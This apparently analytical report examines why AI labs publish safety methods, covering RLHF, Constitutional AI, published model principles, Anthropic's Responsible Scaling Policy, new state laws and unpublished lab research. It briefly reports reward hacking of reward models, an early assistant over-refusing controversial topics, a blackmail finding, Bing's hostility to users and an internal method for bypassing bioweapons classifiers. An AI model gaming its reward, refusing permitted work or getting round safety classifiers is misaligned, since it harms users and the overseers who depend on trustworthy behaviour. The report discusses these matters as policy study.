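Selective openness fits the evidence much better. Anthropic used Google's transcoders, Google adopted an Anthropic design, and outsiders extended the software to more models. Nanda thinks the Jacobian lens is worth trying on Gemini, so a rival may soon use Anthropic's method on its own flagship model. Recruitment probably played a part too, since junior researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme led the circuit-tracing project and got public credit for it.

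Sincere concern for safety would also lead a lab to publish these methods, especially alongside the awkward finding about blackmail. The methods have some commercial value too. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to find the training data that made an early Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages, and its competitors can now look for similar faults in their own products.

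Supervised access would reveal more about labs' motives for withholding weights than another release of code would. Anthropic could let an independent team choose the scenarios, run the lens on Claude inside Anthropic's offices, and publish whatever it found. Google could do the same with Gemini. Both companies could still charge for their models or withdraw them. Because the weights would stay private, fear of criminals misusing public weights would be no reason to refuse. Fear of theft might be a reason until the safeguards were good enough. A lab that still refused once they were would probably be protecting its trade secrets or its reputation.

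## Human-feedback training and Constitutional AI: safety methods that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI both began as safety research, and both made models easier to sell. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published RLHF in 2017, and it has since spread to nearly every chatbot, although no law required it. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in 2022, and it has also spread to competitors. Interpretability tools, by contrast, have spread mainly among researchers.

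### Training on comparisons

Some goals are hard to define but easy to recognise. For example, most people can say which of two backflips looks better, even without a formula for a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the system practised to get high scores from it. People judged under 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

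The same method works for written answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and two scores give the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the person prefers B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Repeating this over thousands of quick choices produces a consistent scale, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a number for each player.

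Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Contractors ranked the answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
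3. The model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model by writing answers that score well but that people wouldn't like. Christiano's team found that collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

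OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. On requests like those its customers sent, raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results on harm were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did no better without that instruction. When asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Human feedback had mostly made the model better at doing what users wanted, even when they wanted something harmful.

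OpenAI used human feedback again to train ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. By mid-2023, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also used human feedback to train their chatbots.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues measured some of each for InstructGPT. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day). The final stage of human-feedback training took 60, less than 2% as much.

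At first, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had a low tax, and warned that developers might not adopt methods with a high one. In commercial terms, the tax on RLHF was probably negative. Suppose a safety method costs a lab $2 million and drives away $3 million of sales. Its tax is $5 million. If the method instead attracts $60 million of extra sales, its tax is minus $58 million, and even a lab with no interest in safety would use it.

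### Replacing the raters with written principles

Anthropic found that training on human feedback could also make a model less useful. Its raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so its early assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Changing the training objective was also slow, because it meant collecting new human labels.

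*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaces people's judgements about harm with roughly ten written principles, called a constitution. The researchers start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked what is harmful about its answer, the model replies that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against breaking in. After several rounds with principles chosen at random, they use the final answers as training examples.

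The second stage resembles RLHF. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits one of the principles. Those choices train the reward model to recognise harm, while people's comparisons still teach it what is helpful.

The assistant trained with Constitutional AI was less harmful than Anthropic's earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness, and it explained its refusals. The comparison was somewhat biased in its favour, because Anthropic had told the raters to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless.

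Constitutional AI made safety training less expensive by reducing the need for human labels, and it made models more useful by reducing unhelpful refusals. It also helped developers who had no human judgements about harm to train on. Bai and colleagues noted that companies often keep such labels private, so a competitor that had read about RLHF still had to hire its own raters. With Constitutional AI, it could use a capable model instead, and the method should work better as models improve.

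### What competitors took

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had its model judge its own answers to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer, and counted repeated judgements as votes. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, six votes raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%, compared with 88.7% for the best Claude model tested. DeepSeek credits Constitutional AI for the approach. But AI feedback can improve answers of every kind, so DeepSeek's use of it is poor evidence that the company shares Anthropic's concern about harm.

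These methods also spread because researchers changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 paper and later on Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, and Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have struggled to keep RLHF to itself.

Developers have since extended both methods more than replaced them. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls Constitutional AI a leading way to encode values, and says methods relying on people are costly and have diminishing returns. OpenAI's variant, deliberative alignment, teaches reasoning models to think through written rules before they answer.

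Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, put the effect of constitutional training into a small add-on to a model's weights, whose strength a developer can adjust after training. At higher settings the model resists more attempts to get around its safeguards, but it also complies with fewer harmless requests. The developer can therefore choose how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and a company worried about losing customers will be tempted to choose a low setting.

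### Methods that only cost something

RLHF and Constitutional AI suggest that a safety method will spread without outside pressure if it improves the product. Two successes aren't enough to establish that, so it helps to look at methods that don't improve the product.

In one example from 2021, Ngo and co-authors removed training documents that made certain harmful phrases likely. The resulting model wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting language. This filter doesn't appear to have become standard, although nobody seems to have counted its users. Some developers do filter out other hazardous material, but disappointing results like OpenAI's with gpt-oss could limit the spread of filtering as much as the loss in performance does.

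OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss is a better test of the tax explanation because it costs money, doesn't improve the product, and may reveal a reason not to release the model. Meta did not mention such a test when it announced Muse Spark Open, 14 months after OpenAI published the method. The tax explanation predicts this, but it is only one company's decision.

A safety method can spread without making a model better. xAI and Meta both used Petri, an auditing tool, perhaps because an audit costs little compared with training and a company can advertise a good score. Improving the product therefore helps a method spread but isn't necessary if the method costs little enough.

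### Did RLHF help safety or speed up the race?

A safety method that attracts customers also gives companies more reason to build powerful models quickly. Research that makes AI both safer and more capable or profitable is often called dual-use, and RLHF is the most disputed example.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to solve basic problems before they could make progress on harder ones. More ambitious safety proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their claims, use many of the same techniques.

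Christiano also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that other people would have developed it eventually, and that training a model on good examples worked nearly as well. Avoiding RLHF could have made progress more abrupt, he thought, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then caught up quickly. He guessed that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

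Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of its success. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this. If he is right, RLHF made it possible to sell ChatGPT by making the model safer.

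Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's free and simple interface, and to the public's surprise at how good models had become. He accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, but estimated that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by only one to four weeks. Habryka thought the added money would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building human-level systems. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

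The evidence on how much RLHF mattered was weak on both sides. Christiano relied on comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with a reward model. The reward-model version was only modestly better, but the two may have differed in other ways. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been so hostile to users that he called it "economically unviable". He took this as a sign of what happened without RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

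Another commenter objected that if someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work couldn't have done much good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well as the good. The early start was worthwhile only if safety researchers gained more from it than the companies racing to build stronger models did. Losing a few weeks would do little harm if the early work gave researchers years of practice with real systems. The possibility of a much worse race is harder to weigh against that benefit, because nobody can observe how Google and Microsoft would have behaved without ChatGPT.

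Most of this argument concerns developing RLHF and releasing ChatGPT, and publication may have mattered less. OpenAI published its InstructGPT results in March 2022. Habryka wrote that when ChatGPT launched eight months later, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system. He may have underestimated the method's spread, since Bai and colleagues were already calling it "widely used" that December. But if he was broadly right, a paper reporting a negative tax did not convince competitors, and many waited until they saw ChatGPT succeed.

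### Principles that anyone can copy

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given away the written principles they use in training. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. It put the February 2025 version in the public domain so that others could adapt it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Anthropic did the same with a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* describes the document as the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

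Anthropic could not have kept its constitution entirely secret. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025, before Anthropic had published it. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training.

Both companies use their documents in training. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training examples and rank answers. OpenAI gives the Model Spec to human raters as a rule book, uses it in deliberative alignment, and tests whether models follow it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025).

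The two documents lead to different behaviour in some cases, as McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, explain.

| Issue | Claude's constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Explains values and the reasons for them | Gives principles with examples of good and bad answers |
| Reporting wrongdoing on its own initiative | Only with overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes | Forbidden |
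| White lies | Almost never | Sometimes allowed |
| Objecting to the document itself | Claude might judge part of it unethical | The model should follow it |

No other large developer appears to have adopted either document. In August 2026, McMullan and Frazier found that only Anthropic and OpenAI published stand-alone documents of this kind. Meta, Google and xAI did not, although Meta had used its own principles to judge its Petri audit.

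A Danish proposal suggests that even sympathetic readers of a lab's constitution may prefer to write their own. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that a publicly built national model needs principles drawn up with the country's citizens, because otherwise it may inherit the norms of the leading AI companies. The paper proposes recording lasting disagreements in the text, with minority views alongside the main one. In its simulations, the process held up when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee members acted in good faith.

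The tax explanation doesn't necessarily predict that competitors will use these documents, even though copying them is free. A competitor would still have to work out how to make a model follow the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", and it leaves out the details of training.

Publishing such a document also makes a company's failures easier to see. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, and in March 2026 it released tests that measure how well they do. A competitor that published a similar document would invite similar scrutiny, with no obvious gain in sales.

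BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* interprets Anthropic's release of the constitution into the public domain as a strategic choice. Anthropic may have hoped its text would become the industry standard, but rival labs have not yet adopted it. Legal pressure could at least get them to publish their own constitutions. McMullan and Frazier think that the US government could probably require AI companies to disclose their constitutions, but that the First Amendment would make it much harder for it to dictate the values in them.

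## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an industry standard

Rival labs have copied the outline of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, though they haven't adopted Claude's constitution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies within eight months of the first version, and three American states have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish one. Anthropic has rewritten its policy and withdrawn its best-known promise, to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

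### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. It covered only catastrophes that wouldn't have happened without the model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic credited the general idea to two outside parties, the RLHF researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities.

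The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but wasn't reliable enough to add much risk. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

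The biological weapons threshold shows how the parts fitted together:

1. **Threshold.** A model was ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophic attack, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic counted anything the model could do after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. For a $100 million model, that allows almost $1 million, which is plenty to remove its refusals, so a model couldn't stay below the threshold just by refusing.
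2. **Tests.** Anthropic promised to look for warning signs every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If the danger began at 600 units of compute, the warning signs would appear at 100. A test at 99 units might find nothing, but the next would come by 396, still well short of 600.
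3. **Training.** If a test found warning signs, Anthropic had to pause training unless its security was ready. Criminals had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and even a government had to find it expensive.
4. **Release.** Experts would then spend dozens of hours trying to get serious help with a weapon from the model while its safeguards were running. Anthropic could release the model only if they failed.

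Anthropic noted that the last step, the expert test, might be "difficult or impossible" for an ASL-3 model to pass if its weights were public, so the rule burdened open-weight developers more than closed ones. The policy also called for Anthropic to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, which would slow the spread of dangerous models and protect trade secrets.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own model added, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. This ruled out the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI later used for gpt-oss.

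### What rivals copied and what they changed

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both used the same basic method of naming dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds for them, testing models against those thresholds and requiring stronger safeguards for models that cross them. In its review of the Responsible Scaling Policy's effects, Anthropic (2026) takes credit for encouraging both frameworks and says some companies also built biological weapons classifiers similar to its own.

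The timing makes this plausible, but ARC Evals was also promoting responsible scaling policies, and the British government was already advocating them in 2023, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges.

The copies differed from Anthropic's original. OpenAI rated each danger separately, so a model could be rated High for biology and lower for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's first policy gave the whole model one level. Anthropic moved towards separate thresholds in October 2024. OpenAI's 2025 revision also let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is close to what a footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out.

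At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised governments that they would publish frameworks of their own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set, which made Anthropic's promise to pause look like an industry norm. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR (formerly ARC Evals) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The number may have grown since, because the law now requires some developers to publish one.

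In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that hiring helps good practices spread. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few candidates did so, those companies usually became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for researchers has helped spread safety policies, and rivals have copied practices that helped Anthropic recruit.

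#### Following the policy

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing can make tests worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. But Anthropic was judging its own failure to meet targets it had set, and it also chose the new targets.

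In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic wanted governments to take over part of this job. In *The case for targeted regulation*, it called responsible scaling policies a "prototype" for regulation and admitted that the public had no way to check whether a company was following its own policy. Lawmakers have since adopted much of the idea.

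| Measure | Status | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | None required |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Write a framework and report to the EU on each covered model | Outside evaluators in many cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law since 2025 | Similar to California's | None required |
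| Illinois's SB 315 | Law since 2026 | Similar to California's | Yearly audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, from September 2026 | Open the company to outside evaluators | Encouraged, not required |

Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. Congress is also considering a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require published frameworks, independent audits and incident reports nationwide, according to the press release *What They're Saying*.

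The state laws follow the form of Anthropic's policy more than its content. They don't specify how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must stop, so a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing and following it. The Illinois audits have the same limit, since they mostly check whether a developer follows its own policy and makes the disclosures the law requires. The audits also give developers a reason to promise less, because each added commitment is one more that an auditor could find they had broken.

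The California and New York laws probably do little to protect Anthropic from small competitors. According to Lawfare, they apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although start-ups dispute that the exemption spares them the cost. Most American competitors above that threshold already had frameworks.

For the same reason, Anthropic's support for these laws is weak evidence that it is sacrificing anything. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois bill that neither company expected compliance to be burdensome.

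### The Massachusetts bills

Massachusetts is a better test because Anthropic and OpenAI wanted different rules there. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a milder version of the bill Anthropic was backing, one without independent tests every six months.

The state Senate then passed a version stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it required the independent reviews every 120 days. The evaluators would judge whether a model could contribute to a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. They would do so independently of the developer's own guidelines, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The state would publish the findings but couldn't use them to halt development.

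Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help defenders, and said it preferred states to follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

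OpenAI's complaint about delay has some merit. A developer that releases a new model every two months could face a review of one model while preparing to launch the next. But the comparison with Illinois shows that OpenAI also wants to avoid having an outsider decide what counts as dangerous.

Anthropic's policy already commits it to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, so it would have much of the material ready for an evaluator. The rule would therefore be easier for Anthropic to follow than for a competitor with no such routine. Anthropic would still give up some control, because its policy requires outside review of those reports only in certain circumstances and lets Anthropic choose the reviewers.

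The proposal may not become law, because the House version of the bill has no AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December. The bill will fail if they don't agree by 5 January 2027.

### The third version

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

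| Subject | First version (2023) | Third version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay in two specified competitive situations; otherwise decide case by case |
| More dangerous future models | Define each level and its safeguards in advance | Recommend that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements tied to each level | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
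| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review of risk assessments | No general requirement | Required in some circumstances |

#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases the change on a collective action problem. The risk to the public depends on what every developer does, so if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development. The careful companies would also lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

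The fact that several companies are building dangerous models does not by itself justify one company's decision not to pause. Suppose four developers each pose an independent 2% risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8%, and if one developer stops, it falls to about 5.9%. A pause by one careful company would therefore help, unless it made the others more dangerous or stopped that company from doing work that made everyone safer. Anthropic believes its own pause would have such effects, and it may be right, but any leading lab could make the same claim.

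Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen because the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer easily show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

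Anthropic found the federal government more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also concluded that some safeguards it expected to need would be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting weights against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have set easier requirements for its higher levels and claimed to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

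#### When Anthropic would still delay

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) keeps two commitments to delay models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that all its competitors in this position have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

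Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when keeping a promise to stop would put a lab at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other situations.

#### The criticism

The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complains that Anthropic will no longer withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. It also asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" This is a serious problem for a policy meant to set an example, because other companies that copied its thresholds can just as easily copy the exception.

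Some readers also felt misled about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the move away from hard commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that earlier descriptions of such policies had included a promise to delay development "if needed", and that it would be strange to read an unstated exception into that promise for when competitors weren't delaying.

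The softer goals have produced some work. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for bypassing its biological weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic, which set the goal and graded the result itself, marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

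### A threshold reached

One threshold in the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet this threshold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define.

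*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself, but it was uncertain.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry show that even teams backed by powerful governments can't steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. The difference between the recommendation and the plan is roughly what Anthropic gave up when it stopped making unilateral promises. Under the approach in the policy's first version, it would have had to pause until the required security was in place.

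Anthropic slowed down somewhat. It postponed its next round of pre-training and promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model needed 60 days to help produce the next one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, and the wait Amodei wants would lengthen it to between 120 and 150 days.

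The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). It does look short given the danger Amodei describes. But the gap between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect from a company that wants a slower race but won't slow down much alone, whether its reason is safety or market share.

### Spreading good practice, or writing rules it already meets?

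Anthropic published its policy when no law required it, disclosed its own lapses and backed proposed Massachusetts legislation that would let outsiders publicly contradict the company. It also wants the law to require a longer waiting period than it has adopted itself. These actions are consistent with a leader trying to raise standards, and the last two are hard to reconcile with a company that wants to make compulsory only what it already does.

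Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic benefits when its policy becomes the industry standard. Anthropic had a safety framework two years before California required one, so it could comply with little extra work. Its original tests for ASL-3 models suited companies that keep their weights closed.

Anthropic's influence on legislation has also worried people who share its stated concerns. In October 2026, safety advocates objected that a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

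The rules passed so far support the first reading somewhat better. The state laws let developers release weights, exempt most small companies and require large ones mainly to provide documents they already had, so Anthropic gained little advantage over any of them. The compulsory testing Amodei advocates could give Anthropic a larger one if a model could pass only with safeguards that its developer controls.

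The best explanation for why Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy is that it wanted to set an industry standard. It published the policy early, in a form that was easy to copy, and has kept trying to influence later versions of the standard through legislation. However, it doesn't control what others adopt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed the thresholds, and lawmakers left out the promise to pause.

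The idea that Anthropic is trying to raise rivals' costs correctly predicts that it would campaign to make its practices compulsory, but not that it would publish detailed examples of how to comply or give away testing software such as Petri. Amodei's own account of how practices spread gives unusually direct support to the recruitment explanation.

Sincere concern for safety explains this case less well than the earlier ones, because dropping a commitment once it becomes burdensome was supposed to count against that explanation. Anthropic dropped this commitment before it faced the full burden, but when it could already see that burden coming. A company that cared only about safety might have done the same if it believed that pausing alone would achieve nothing. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, and the policy's only stated exception for a reckless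 competitor was an extreme emergency.

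## Safety work the labs do not publish

Every case so far began with something a lab had released, which could make the labs look more open than they are. The work they keep private is harder to count, because outsiders learn about it only when someone discloses it.

### What staff have said

In 2025 a participant in the MATS training programme looked up the labs' publication policies, questioned current and former employees, and collected what others had written in public for *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the LessWrong forum.

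Current and former OpenAI employees give different accounts of how much safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical dangers such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, but that most of their work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company published most of its research on existential risk, but later warned that colleagues might feel more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

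French-Owen and Gao could both be right. Practical safety work, such as a better filter, goes straight into a product and doesn't need a paper first. Research on dangers that don't exist yet has no product to go into, so it naturally results in a paper.

Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other in 2025, gave similar answers. They said that researchers there were largely free to publish, but that not everything was published, and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The researcher asked in 2023 added that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially.

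The author was confident that labs withhold some safety research but much less sure why, and thought most of the withholding probably had innocent reasons. The comparison between companies is also weaker than it looks, because most of OpenAI's critics had left the company, while the Anthropic researchers apparently still worked at Anthropic, and people tend to speak more freely about a former employer.

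### Embargoes and approvals

The evidence about Google DeepMind comes mainly from the Financial Times. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the newspaper reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and that researchers needed several approvals to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

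A six-month embargo is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of closed models' lead over open ones, so competitors could work out a paper's findings before it was published. Such a rule protects a commercial advantage well, but it would also delay a safety method until after the models that most needed it had been released.

It is unclear how many safety papers the embargo delayed. DeepMind published its large Gemma Scope 2 release eight months after the report, so it hadn't stopped sharing safety tools. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the scientists also described DeepMind holding back research that showed its own models performing worse, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Embarrassment explains only the first. DeepMind may have held back the second because publishing a competitor's weaknesses might have looked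 like an attack, and OpenAI could have responded by publishing weaknesses in DeepMind's models.

Wired, citing four anonymous sources, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the report and OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. Miles Brundage made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Forecasts of job losses aren't a safety method, but a company that is reluctant to publish them may also be reluctant to publish the results of a failed safety test.

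In November 2026 the public learned from journalists, not from a lab's report, that some staff thought their employers' unreleased models were too dangerous ever to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Fears aren't research findings, but people who could point to a published result would have less reason to speak to a reporter anonymously.

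### Constitutional Classifiers: a partial release

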